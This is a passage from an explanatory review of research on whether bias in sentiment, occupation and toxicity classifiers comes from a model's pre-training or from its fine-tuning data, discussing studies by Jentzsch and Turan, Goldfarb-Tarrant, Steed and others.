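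The first test used sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the true feature was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the model stopped making mistakes once 200 of the 200,000 examples (0.1%) were counterexamples. The model still made mistakes even with far more counterexamples when the true feature was that the first and last numbers matched, which took more than a thousand times as many bits to encode.

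They then fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of true and spurious features. In one pair, the true feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" removes only the true one, which makes the sentence a counterexample. For each pair, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples with which the model performed almost perfectly.

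The easier the true feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5, another pre-trained language model, and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. When the true feature was the easier one, models could learn to use it even without counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't established that extractability causes the difference, which would require changing extractability before fine-tuning while keeping everything else the same.

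In sentiment classification, the true feature is the writer's opinion, and the spurious one might be a dialect. When most training posts in that dialect are positive, a negative post in it is a counterexample. If extractability works the same way here, a base model that represents dialect clearly and opinion poorly would need many counterexamples before it stopped using dialect. Lovering and colleagues didn't test demographic cues, but in the tweet experiments, dialect was easier to recognise than sentiment.

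The linear formula can give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose three base models start with no link between the cue and sentiment, but the first represents the cue twice as strongly as the second, and the third half as strongly as the second. Doubling the strength of a feature quadruples its variance, so training moves its weight four times as fast. If the second model has ηv = 0.01 and the task data favour an effect of 1, then after 100 steps the cue's effects are 0.98, 0.63 and 0.22 respectively. The models learn very different amounts of bias from the same data only because they represent the cue differently. Strength is a crude stand-in for extractability, which also depends on how complicated the feature is.

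Better pre-training can also help a model ignore superficial cues. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes fine-tuning RoBERTa on sentences where a simple surface feature and a linguistic one predicted the label equally well. Pre-training could make the model prefer the linguistic feature, but only with abundant data. A larger pre-training corpus might therefore make a model less likely to use superficial cues from its task data, even if it also brings in more stereotypes.

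The way engineers set a base model's initial weights, before any training, can also affect the results of fine-tuning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers multiplied some of a small network's initial weights by a constant, pre-trained the network on arithmetic problems, then fine-tuned it on related ones. Smaller constants generally led to lower error after fine-tuning. The task was far from sentiment classification, but the scale of the initial weights is another reason two base models could respond differently to the same fine-tuning data.

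### The same pattern with rewards

The studies described so far trained models on labelled examples. Developers of chatbots also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes texts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether extractability and evidence also matter in reinforcement learning.

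In one experiment, GPT-2 was given the beginnings of film reviews and rewarded for continuing some positively and others negatively. In one version, the continuation was supposed to be positive only if a rating at the start of the prompt was above 6 out of 10. In the training data, the word "review" appeared before the high ratings, so the model could earn the reward by looking for that word instead.

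When the true feature was very easy to detect, the model ignored the spurious one without any counterexamples. Three harder features needed 1%, 5% and 50% counterexamples. The hardest required the model to judge prompts by their white space. In that case, training with many counterexamples also made the model write negative continuations when it should have written positive ones.

These results support both hypotheses but aren't entirely consistent. When a test prompt contained only the true feature, training on more counterexamples helped in some versions of the task but not in others. Cruz and colleagues also left out training runs in which the model failed to learn the basic task. They used only one spurious feature at a time, and their prompts had no demographic cues.

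### Old abilities under a thin new layer

A model can stop showing an association without losing it. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) looked inside small models and found that fine-tuning usually left the old abilities in place and added a small, localised change on top, which the paper calls a wrapper.

In their main experiment, the researchers pre-trained a model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, they trained it almost entirely on counting the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always contained one more "b" than "a". The model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one, and it did well on new strings only when this relationship held.

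After the researchers fine-tuned the model with a small step size, deleting just 5 to 15 of its neurons restored its ability to count "a" and damaged its ability to count "b". Separate classifiers could still recover the number of "a"s from the model's internal layers. Retraining the model to count "a" restored that ability in about 3,000 steps. A comparison model first trained to count "b" needed 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and learned it only with a larger step size.

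Step size made a considerable difference. With larger steps, fine-tuning sometimes also changed the underlying computation, and the classifiers recovered less of the old information. The wrapper is therefore common when the steps are small, but fine-tuning does not always produce it.

In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues took models that write short children's stories and fine-tuned them, using several methods, to stop including plot twists. They then trained the models to write twists again. After only 30 steps, between 44% and 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on the method and the step size, compared with 31% for a model whose pre-training had included no twists.

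The finding may not apply to stereotypes, because they are associations, while counting letters and writing plot twists are abilities. If it does apply, a sentiment classifier could pass a test for gender bias while its lower layers still held the base model's associations with women. Those associations would be harmless as long as they didn't affect the score, but a developer who later fine-tuned the classifier for another task might bring them back without adding any biased data.

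The counting experiment also shows how pre-training and fine-tuning can work together. The model already had an ability that happened to predict the new labels, and fine-tuning needed only a small adjustment to use it. Similarly, a base model that can already distinguish dialects might need only a slight change to use dialect as a sign of sentiment.

### From book ratings to other products

Roh and colleagues also tested their argument on Amazon ratings. They fine-tuned T5 to predict how many stars a customer would give a book, using ratings from the first four years of the data, then tested it on seven other kinds of product, such as watches, toys and furniture. For comparison, they trained only the last layer of the same base model in a second version and started a third from random weights. They measured root-mean-square error in stars, so lower is better.

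| Training method | Books from the same period | Recent books | Other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model fine-tuned | 1.39 | 1.54 | 2.03 |
| Only the last layer trained | 1.45 | 1.53 | 1.76 |
| Trained from scratch | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.49 |

Fine-tuning the whole model gave the best result on familiar data and the worst on other products. An error of 2.03 is very poor, because always guessing three stars would never give an error above 2. One would expect this result if the model had combined unhelpful associations from pre-training and fine-tuning. But the researchers didn't identify any such associations in the Amazon data, and fine-tuning could also have damaged useful features of the base model.

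The pattern was weaker elsewhere. The three methods did almost equally well on recent books. In a similar test, where the models had to predict film ratings for unfamiliar genres, fine-tuning the whole model did worse than training the last layer (1.27 against 1.22) but slightly better than training from scratch (1.29).

These errors measure how badly a model fails when the data change, which is different from demographic bias. How well a model does on furniture doesn't determine whether it treats women and men alike.

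The main Amazon test also isn't sentiment classification in the usual sense, because the model received the customer's number and the product's title and number, but not the review. When Roh and colleagues added the text of the reviews, fine-tuning the whole model went from the worst method to the best. On data unlike the training data, the error was 0.80 for the fully fine-tuned model, 1.09 for the one trained from scratch and 1.49 for the one with only its last layer trained. Pre-training on general text is very useful for reading reviews but helps little with interpreting customer numbers.

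## Which stage is the source of bias in sentiment classifiers?

Pre-training and fine-tuning both contribute to bias in sentiment classifiers, and the evidence doesn't show that either stage always contributes more. Four studies tried to separate their effects by changing the base model or the task data and measuring the bias again. The choice of base model often made the larger difference, but base models differ in much more than the stereotypes in their pre-training text.

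All four studies mainly test subject bias, by swapping words such as "he" and "she".

### Film reviews without the gender words

Jentzsch and Turan make the most direct case that the bias comes from pre-training. They fine-tuned seven public base models on 25,000 IMDb film reviews and tested them on another 25,000. Reviews with up to four stars out of ten counted as negative and those with seven or more as positive. The base models were DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and two versions each of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which saves memory by using the same weights in every layer.

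They made three versions of the training reviews. The first kept the gender words. The second left them out, so "she saves the film" became "saves the film". The third included every review twice, once with only male gender words and once with only female ones, so that neither gender was associated with a particular label. If the reviews had taught the classifiers to prefer one gender, deleting or balancing the gender words should have reduced the bias.

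With three lists of gender words, this produced 63 results. Jentzsch and Turan count these as 63 classifiers, but only 49 were distinct, because they count each of the seven trained on unaltered reviews once per word list. The bias was highly significant in 57 of the results. The male versions scored higher in 41 of these and the female versions in 16.

The table gives the mean absolute gap on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the three word lists. It leaves out reviews whose score didn't change.

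| Base model | Gender words kept | Deleted | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.0034 | 0.0035 | 0.0034 |
| BERT, base size | 0.0039 | 0.0045 | 0.0035 |
| BERT, large | 0.0061 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| RoBERTa, base size | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0024 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0030 |
| ALBERT, base size | 0.0073 | 0.0064 | 0.0085 |
| ALBERT, large | 0.0138 | 0.0079 | 0.0069 |

The gaps differed far more between base models than between the three kinds of training data, except for the large ALBERT model, whose gap halved. Larger versions of the same model tended to be more biased. Jentzsch and Turan concluded that the bias most likely came from the base models, but didn't rule out that fine-tuning adds bias in other cases. Steed and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on other tasks.

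The best evidence for their view comes from deleting all 341 pairs of gender words from the training reviews. Fine-tuning then couldn't teach the classifier anything about "she" directly, yet replacing "he" with "she" in a test review still changed the score. The base model must have contributed to this, perhaps through the features it passed to the new head.

### Another reading of the same results

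The mean gap, which shows whether a classifier consistently prefers one gender, changed much more with the training data. Its average absolute size was 0.0031 with unaltered reviews and 0.0011 with balanced ones. Balancing reduced it in 15 of 21 comparisons. For the base-size RoBERTa model, it fell from between 0.0016 and 0.0020 to at most 0.0002. All six results without a highly significant bias came from balanced data.

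Balancing therefore removed much of the consistent preference for one gender but left the classifiers about as sensitive to individual swaps as before. Some of that sensitivity may have little to do with gender. For example, the longest word list replaces "guy" with "gal", and a classifier might react to "gal" because it is an unusual word.

The drop in the mean gap doesn't prove that the original reviews caused the preference. Training on balanced data teaches the classifier to ignore gender words, which would also erase a preference learned in pre-training.

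Deleting the words is a better test of the source because it removes the information without teaching the classifier to ignore it. Deletion lowered the average size of the mean gap from 0.0031 to 0.0022, but the large ALBERT model accounts for the whole decrease. Among the other six base models, the average rose slightly, from 0.0017 to 0.0020. These results support Jentzsch and Turan's conclusion better than the balancing results do.

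But deletion doesn't remove every gender cue. The shortest word list contains only pronouns, so "actress" and "mother" stay in the training reviews. If reviews that mention actresses tend to be negative, the classifier can learn a low weight for "actress" and carry it over to "she", because the base model represents the two words similarly. Even the longest list leaves actors' names, the film's genre and the reviewer's style in place.

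The seven base models also make a poor test of how pre-training text affects bias. According to Jentzsch and Turan, all of them learned from similar material, namely books and English Wikipedia. The models differed much more in design and size than in the associations in their pre-training text. One design might represent gender more clearly than another and so learn more bias from the same reviews.

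Accuracy is another possible explanation, since a poorly trained classifier may react more to any change in wording. The ALBERT classifiers were the most biased and among the least accurate. The base-size one classified only 69% of the unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 80% to 82% for the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Across all 63 results, higher accuracy went with a smaller mean absolute gap (a correlation of −0.48).

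Jentzsch and Turan don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, but they retrained classifiers in 21 conditions with different batch sizes (the number of reviews processed before each update) and saw no sign that batch size affected the bias. This makes their main pattern less likely to be an accident of training, although it doesn't show how much each result would vary between seeds.

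These gaps are all small, ranging from about 0.002 to 0.017, or less than 2% of the scale. A gap of 0.002 could change a review's label only if its score was already almost exactly at the cut-off. With 25,000 test reviews, even a gap with no practical effect can be highly statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence about the source of slight preferences than about the source of harmful ones.

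### Classifiers with no pre-training

In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that a classifier without pre-training was more biased than a pre-trained one, which is evidence against pre-training being the main source of bias. They trained both to predict star ratings from the same Amazon reviews. The pre-trained classifier was BERT, with a separate version pre-trained for each language. The other was a support vector machine that treated each review as an unordered collection of words.

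They did this in English, Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish, testing for gender bias in every language and for bias related to race or immigration in all but Chinese. Each test used about 2,000 to 6,400 pairs of sentences. The classifiers without pre-training were the most biased in every language, for both kinds of bias, but not always against the disadvantaged group; they often gave men the lower scores.

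Task data alone can therefore produce considerable bias, and pre-training can reduce the total. One reason may be that product reviews rarely mention Turkish or Korean people. If only four reviews mention a group and three of them happen to be negative, a classifier with no other knowledge of the language may learn to treat the group's name as a sign of negative sentiment. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues raise the possibility that pre-training reduces biases from small samples like this.

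The two kinds of classifier also made different mistakes. In German, replacing an unmarked person with a member of a minority often changed the support vector machine's label from very positive to very negative. BERT's labels changed less, for example from neutral to negative.

A support vector machine adds up word weights, which could explain these extreme changes. Suppose a sentence scores 1.2 for five stars, 1.0 for one star, and lower for the other ratings. If swapping in a word for a minority adds 0.3 to the one-star score, the label drops from five stars to one. The swap adds the same 0.3 in every sentence, so it repeatedly causes the same kind of error. BERT's representation of the word depends on context, so the effect of the swap can vary between sentences.

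BERT's lower mean gap partly reflects cancellation, since the German BERT classifier also made more changes in the minority's favour.

The comparison's main weakness is that the classifiers differed in more than pre-training. BERT also has a completely different design and was much better at the task. On F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, the support vector machines scored 0.38 to 0.53 and the BERT classifiers scored 0.56 to 0.65. A cleaner comparison would train BERT's architecture from random weights on the same reviews. Even that would show only whether pre-training raised or lowered the total bias. The bias that remained in the pre-trained classifier could still come mostly from pre-training.

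Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also saved copies of their classifiers throughout fine-tuning and found no clear trend in the bias. This fits poorly with the simple formula for a shared cue, which predicts a steady change. Random variation may have hidden such a change, or bias in real networks may not change steadily.

### Changing the base model and the reviews separately

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, used a more careful design. They studied a common solution for developers who have too few labelled reviews in a language such as Japanese, which is to fine-tune a base model pre-trained on many languages on English reviews, then use it on Japanese text. This changes both the base model and the task data, so they added an intermediate version that changes only the base model.

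| Set-up | Pre-training text | Reviews for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Single-language | Japanese | 200,000 in Japanese |
| Intermediate | Many languages | The same 200,000 in Japanese |
| Cross-lingual | Many languages | About 2.2 million in English |

If the intermediate classifier is more biased than the single-language one, the increase comes from the base model, because both use the same reviews. If the cross-lingual classifier is more biased than the intermediate one, the increase comes from the change in reviews. Both comparisons cover the same five languages as before.

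| Test | Larger effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, Japanese | Base model | Bias against men appeared |
| Gender, English | Base model | Bias increased |
| Gender, German | Base model | Bias decreased |
| Gender, Spanish | Base model | Bias decreased |
| Gender, Chinese | English reviews | Direction reversed, with more extreme errors |
| Race, German | Base model | Bias increased sharply |
| Immigrant background, Spanish | English reviews | Bias increased |
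| Race, Japanese and English | Neither | Little overall change |

The base model usually had the larger effect, except on Chinese gender bias and Spanish bias against immigrants. For Chinese gender bias, the single-language and cross-lingual classifiers had mean gaps of similar size in opposite directions. But the single-language classifier mostly moved labels by one star, while the cross-lingual classifier often switched them between one star and five.

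In German, the two changes had opposite effects on bias. With the multilingual base model, the classifier often gave the lowest rating to sentences about racial minorities. Fine-tuning on English instead of German reviews reduced this bias, but not to its original level. The effect of the task data can therefore depend on the associations already in the base model, so attributing a single percentage of the bias to each stage would be misleading.

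The researchers had predicted the direction of the gender results from grammar. German and Spanish mark gender on many words, while English, Japanese and Chinese mark it much less. They expected multilingual pre-training to add information about gender for English, Japanese and Chinese, and to dilute it for German and Spanish. The results for all five languages matched the prediction. If each result were an independent coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, but the results aren't independent because all five use the same multilingual base model.

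A serious problem is that the cross-lingual classifiers had more than ten times as much task data as the intermediate classifiers, so any difference in bias could be due to the language of the reviews or the number of them. Except in English, the cross-lingual classifiers had also never been trained to rate reviews in the language of the test, so some of their errors may reflect poor understanding of that language.

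The English results help a little with the first problem. In English, both classifiers learned from English reviews, so they differed mainly in the amount of data. For gender bias, this difference mattered less than the change of base model. The amount of data plausibly mattered less in the other languages too, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

"Pre-training" also covers more than one possible cause of bias. A multilingual model may become more biased because it absorbed stereotypes from other languages, or because it represents each language less well, since it has roughly as many weights for many languages as a single-language model has for one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

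Their results for distilled models, smaller copies such as DistilBERT, support this caution. Distillation reduced racial bias in the cross-lingual classifiers but increased gender bias in German, Spanish and Chinese. A developer could therefore change the bias a great deal by compressing the base model, without deliberately changing its training text.

In early experiments, bias also varied substantially between random seeds, even when performance on reviews was stable. The researchers again combined five training runs, but small differences between set-ups could still be due to chance and deserve little weight.

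### Nineteen Bengali datasets

The three previous comparisons used only a few sources of reviews. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, fine-tuned two base models on each of 19 Bengali sentiment datasets, which averaged about 16,400 labelled texts. The models were BanglaBERT, which was pre-trained specifically on Bengali, and a multilingual version of BERT.

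They tested the resulting 38 classifiers on sentences that mentioned or implied a person's gender, religion or nationality. Of these classifiers, 61% scored men higher and 24% scored women higher. For religion, 61% scored Muslims higher and 24% Hindus. For nationality, 50% scored Bangladeshis higher and 26% Indians.

If the dataset determined the direction of the bias, both base models should be biased toward the same group after training on it. The next table shows how often this happened, based on the directions that Das and colleagues report.

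| Bias | Same direction | Opposite directions | No clear bias in at least one | Same direction expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8.0 |
| Religion | 9 | 4 | 6 | 7.7 |
| Nationality | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5.7 |

The last column accounts for the overall preferences. For gender, 12 of the multilingual classifiers scored men higher and 5 scored women higher, compared with 11 and 4 for BanglaBERT. If the datasets were paired at random, the expected number of matches would be (12 × 11 + 5 × 4) / 19 = 8.0. The actual number was 9, so knowing the direction with one base model barely helps predict it with the other.

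The base model doesn't predict the direction of gender bias well either, since the totals for the two base models are almost identical. The direction may depend on the combination of base model and dataset. But Das and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, and a different random seed might have reversed some of the results.

Results from individual datasets can support either the fine-tuning data or the pre-trained model as the source of bias. With dataset D18, both base models consistently gave Indians more positive labels than Bangladeshis. With D1, the multilingual model gave women more positive labels and BanglaBERT gave men more. Das and colleagues also say that D2 always favours Bangladeshis, but their detailed results show BanglaBERT favouring Indians in nine of ten splits of the test data.

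*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* describes a similar experiment on cognitive biases in chatbot models. Researchers swapped the instruction data of two base models, and the models' bias patterns still grouped more closely by base model than by instruction data. The difference from the Bengali results may be due to the type of bias, the kind of training or the use of repeated runs.

Das and colleagues also looked for a link between the direction of the bias and the backgrounds of the dataset's developers. They found no statistically significant link, but they had information for only 12 datasets, and most of those developers were Muslim men from Bangladesh. With so little variety, the study could easily have missed a real link.

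One example from Das and colleagues comes closer to testing author bias than anything in the other three studies. Bangladeshi speakers usually call water "pani", while Indian speakers of Bengali usually say "jol". A multilingual classifier trained on D1 gave "Water is an important element of the environment" a score of 0.98 with "pani" and 0.11 with "jol". The sentence doesn't mention a person, so the difference can only come from a word that suggests the writer's nationality. However, this is a single example, and they don't report how accurate their classifiers were.

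### Current models

Developers can now get sentiment labels by prompting a large language model, without any task data. Any bias in the labels must come from the model's general training or the prompt. Recent studies of such models confirm that general training can produce bias, but they can't compare its effect with that of fine-tuning on reviews.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested 16 models with downloadable weights. They inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into sentences whose correct label was clear regardless of the name. Averaged over all the tasks, which included sentiment classification, the models treated female politicians more favourably than male ones and Western countries more favourably than countries in the Global South.

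Training the models to follow instructions slightly weakened these biases but didn't change the general pattern. This is consistent with a pre-training bias that persists through later training. But models also associate real names with facts and reputations, so a lower score for a particular politician isn't necessarily a response to gender.

In a smaller study, *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o mini, Mistral and LLaMA showed gender bias for at least one emotion, but GPT-5 mini showed no significant bias. Fine-tuning Mistral removed its detectable bias, which suggests that task training can also reduce bias from the base model.

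Even the strongest models can misclassify reviews of one sentiment more often than the other. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews. All three were 95% to 97% accurate in both languages. In French, they recognised 99.2% of the negative reviews but only 91.6% to 94.4% of the positive ones.

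Rajiv and colleagues didn't compare demographic groups, but the models' errors show how writing style can affect the result. Most of the positive French reviews that the models misclassified contained a word such as "but" or "unfortunately". A satisfied customer who mentions a product's flaws could therefore seem dissatisfied. If one group of customers writes this way more often, its average score will be too low, even though nobody fine-tuned the model on that group's reviews.

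The researchers also tested a smaller model related to BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another but not trained on these reviews. It classified 39 of 250 negative Japanese reviews as positive. Nearly all 39 expressed the complaint indirectly or began with something favourable. The three large models classified 82% to 85% of those 39 reviews correctly, so a more capable base model can also remove an error related to style.

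### The style of a product's audience

In the example of the face cream and the beard trimmer, a classifier could learn to associate women's writing style with satisfaction only because women mostly review the more popular product. None of these studies isolates that effect. Swapping "he" and "she" doesn't test for it, and deleting gender words from the training data wouldn't prevent it, since "so soft" would still appear mostly in positive reviews. The Bengali example with the two words for water involves the writer's vocabulary, but nobody traced the difference in scores to the products or topics that each group writes about. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) also concerns who wrote the text, but a difference in results between male and female authors doesn't by itself show which stage caused it.

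A suitable experiment would use reviews whose authors' gender is known. Researchers would choose two products with different audiences and make several training sets, varying how often each product's reviews are positive. They would fine-tune several base models on every set, with repeated seeds, and test them on women's and men's reviews of a third product, matched by rating. If the gap between the two groups grew with the imbalance in the training data, it would come from the task data. Any gap that remained with balanced data would need another explanation. The experiments with tweets varied the balance of the training data in this way for dialect, but they kept the features from pre-training fixed.

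The four main comparisons leave different questions open:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What the comparison can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Jentzsch and Turan | The design and size of the base model, and the gender words in film reviews | The effect of different pre-training text, or bias from the writer's style |
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, *Bias Beyond English* | BERT or a simpler classifier without pre-training | Whether pre-training or BERT's design reduced the bias, and where BERT's remaining bias came from |
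| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* | Single-language or multilingual pre-training, then local or English reviews | Whether the language or the number of reviews mattered, except in English |
| Das and colleagues | Nineteen datasets and two base models | Which features of a dataset caused the bias, and whether another training run would give the same direction |

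## What do experiments on other tasks show?

Steed and colleagues made drastic changes to a base model before fine-tuning it to sort biographies and to detect toxic comments, and the classifiers' bias hardly changed. In most of the sentiment experiments, however, the choice of base model mattered more than the task data. Experiments on photographs and news summaries also found biases from pre-training in the finished model. Differences in what the task data contain explain much of this disagreement, although no single explanation covers every result.

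### Biographies and comments

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. The first was to infer people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies covering 28 occupations. The researchers removed pronouns from the biographies, so the classifier could pick up gender only from other words, such as "mother". They measured bias by dividing the true positive rate for biographies that originally used "she" by the rate for those that used "he". The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography had used "he", so the ratio for surgeons was about 0.77.

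The second task used just under 130,000 comments from pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Annotators had marked each comment as toxic or not. Here, bias means that the classifier flags harmless comments as toxic more often if they mention a particular group. The researchers tracked 50 terms, including "gay" and "Muslim".

They also measured the base model's bias before fine-tuning. For occupations, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse", after adjusting for how probable each pronoun was with the occupation hidden. For the other groups, they had the model complete phrases such as "my gay friend is" and used a separate sentiment classifier to rate how negative the 20 most likely words were.

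The researchers then changed the base model in several ways. They replaced all its weights with random ones, which amounts to no pre-training, or added random noise to the numbers that represent each word. They also applied a method called SentDebias, which estimates the directions in which those numbers encode gender and subtracts each word's component along them:

new representation = h − γ Σ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩vⱼ

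Here h is the original representation, the vⱼ are the gender directions, and γ sets the strength. A γ of 1 removes the gender component, and a γ of −1 doubles it. The researchers tried values from −50 to 50.

The table compares the resulting classifiers with one built on the ordinary base model. The correlations show whether the same occupations or terms had the most bias.

| Base model | Occupation: accuracy | Occupation: correlation of bias | Toxicity: accuracy | Toxicity: correlation of bias |
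|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 86.3% | 1 | 94.3% | 1 |
| Uniform noise added | 82.1% | 0.67 | 93.1% | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise added | 78.6% | 0.90 | 80.4% | 0.78 |
| No pre-training | 80.4% | 0.93 | 67.4% | 0.64 |

For occupations, the size of the bias also hardly changed. A high correlation doesn't prove this, because halving every gap would leave the correlation at 1. SentDebias reduced the base model's bias as intended, but at every setting the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons described as "he" as those described as "she". In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pre-training modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", stayed the same or grew.

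The model in the bottom row was not trained on any general text, but it learned nearly the same pattern of occupational bias from the biographies alone. This agrees with the sentiment study in which a classifier without pre-training was more biased than a pre-trained one.

### Which source predicts the bias?

Steed and colleagues also used a regression to compare the two sources:

log(true positive rate ratio) = β₁ × base-model bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies + controls

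The share of "she" biographies in each occupation is a proxy for task-data bias. Across the versions of the pre-trained model, the coefficient on the base model's bias (β₁) was −0.018, and the coefficient on the share of "she" biographies (β₂) was 0.633. If that share rises by ten percentage points, the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.0633, which is a rise of about 6.5% in the ratio. Reducing the base model's bias by 0.3, as SentDebias did for nurses, goes with a rise of only 0.5%.

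In ordinary RoBERTa, the base model's bias correlated with the classifier's (0.43), but on its own it explained only 3% of the variation in a regression. Adding the share of "she" biographies raised this to 50% and changed the coefficient for the base model's bias from slightly positive to slightly negative. The two biases therefore seem to correlate mainly because web text and biographies both reflect who does which job.

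The toxicity results are less one-sided. Across the pre-trained versions, a rise of 0.1 in negative sentiment towards a group, about one standard deviation, was associated with a 3.7% rise in false positives. A ten-point rise in the share of the term's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% rise. For ordinary RoBERTa alone, the two coefficients were nearly equal, at 0.591 and 0.650. These results are reasonable evidence for the weak form of the bias transfer hypothesis, in which some pre-training bias carries over to the fine-tuned model.

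The regressions look more precise than they are. The 140 observations for ordinary RoBERTa in the occupation task come from scoring 28 occupations with five sentence templates each, so the classifier's bias takes only 28 different values. Bias from pre-training data and bias from fine-tuning data are also hard to separate because both reflect the same culture.

### A misprinted formula

Steed and colleagues describe their toxicity measure as the classifier's tendency to flag harmless comments, but their printed formula measures something else. Let T be 1 for a toxic comment and T̂ be the classifier's prediction.

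Printed: P(T̂ = 0 | term, T = 1) ÷ P(T̂ = 0 | T = 1)

Described: P(T̂ = 1 | term, T = 0) ÷ P(T̂ = 1 | T = 0)

The printed version uses false negatives, which are toxic comments that the classifier misses. The two versions can give opposite results. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of harmless comments that mention "gay" and 10% of harmless comments overall. Suppose it also misses 5% of toxic comments that mention "gay" and 10% of toxic comments overall. The described ratio is 3 (30% / 10%), which indicates a bias against the term, but the printed ratio is 0.5 (5% / 10%).

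The results fit the description better. The measure rises with the share of toxic mentions, as false positives should. Missed toxic comments should instead become rarer, because the classifier associates the term with toxicity. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (Ali, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, gives the correct formula for a false positive rate, so the mistake is probably only in the earlier paper's printed equation.

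### Why rebalancing and scrubbing failed

Steed and colleagues found that balancing the task data barely changed the pattern of bias. They discarded biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation had as many with "she" as with "he". The correlation in bias between classifiers trained on the original and the balanced data was 0.94. If the task data caused most of the bias, balancing them should have removed most of it.

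Rebalancing changes how many women appear in each occupation but doesn't change how their biographies describe them. Suppose the classifier recognises surgeons only by the word "surgical", which appears in 90% of male surgeons' biographies and 70% of female surgeons'. Its true positive rate will be 0.90 for men and 0.70 for women whether women make up 15% or 50% of the surgeons in the training data.

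Other gendered words also remain in the biographies. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiments with BERT and likewise found that rebalancing didn't help. They then found common words whose representations were close to those of "he" and "she", and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This moved the bias towards zero, and for the ordinary pre-trained model it fell in every occupation. Much of the bias had therefore depended on words that remained after deleting pronouns and rebalancing.

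For the toxicity task, Steed and colleagues deleted comments that mentioned the identity terms. This table shows the correlation between each classifier's bias and the ordinary classifier's bias.

| | Comments with the terms kept | All comments with the terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1 | 0.93 |
| Not pre-trained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when the researchers removed both sources of bias. Even a model without pre-training learned to associate "gay" with toxicity from a small number of mentions in the comments. When the researchers removed those comments, the pre-trained model still made the association. Steed and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult. Their classifier labelled a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic.

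This explains how the paper's two main results can both be true. The task data and the base model could each produce the bias on their own, so neither changing the base model nor scrubbing the task data had much effect on it.

The 0.09 in the bottom right cell is weaker evidence than it looks, because without pre-training the toxicity classifier was only 67.4% accurate even with all the comments, and a poor classifier's mistakes may follow no clear pattern. But Baksi and colleagues found a similar result for occupations. After they deleted the 75 words, a model without pre-training had almost no bias in any occupation.

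### Pre-training on different text

Adding noise to a model or removing its pre-training weakens its general abilities as well as its stereotypes, so changing the text the model learns from is a more precise test.

Ali and colleagues pre-trained BERT in four sizes, from 11 to 110 million weights, on Wikipedia, on a large collection of web pages, or on both. The web pages were more negative than Wikipedia about most of the groups studied, and the models trained on them completed sentences about those groups more negatively. The researchers then fine-tuned all twelve models to detect toxic sentences. The larger models wrongly flagged fewer sentences as toxic and showed smaller differences between groups, regardless of their pre-training text. But all twelve models still had unusually high false positive rates for "gay", "queer" and "homosexual".

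Ali and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, where they think the three terms probably appear more often in toxic sentences. That explanation is doubtful because the fine-tuning sentences came from templates with a slot for the identity term. If every term filled every template, each would appear equally often in toxic and harmless sentences, and something else would have to explain the high rates. The models were also pre-trained for only 8,000 steps, so the experiment may understate the effect of pre-training text.

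Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued RoBERTa's pre-training on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit, after filtering out hateful posts. They then fine-tuned each version on the same examples of hate speech with the same settings, so any consistent difference should come from the additional pre-training.

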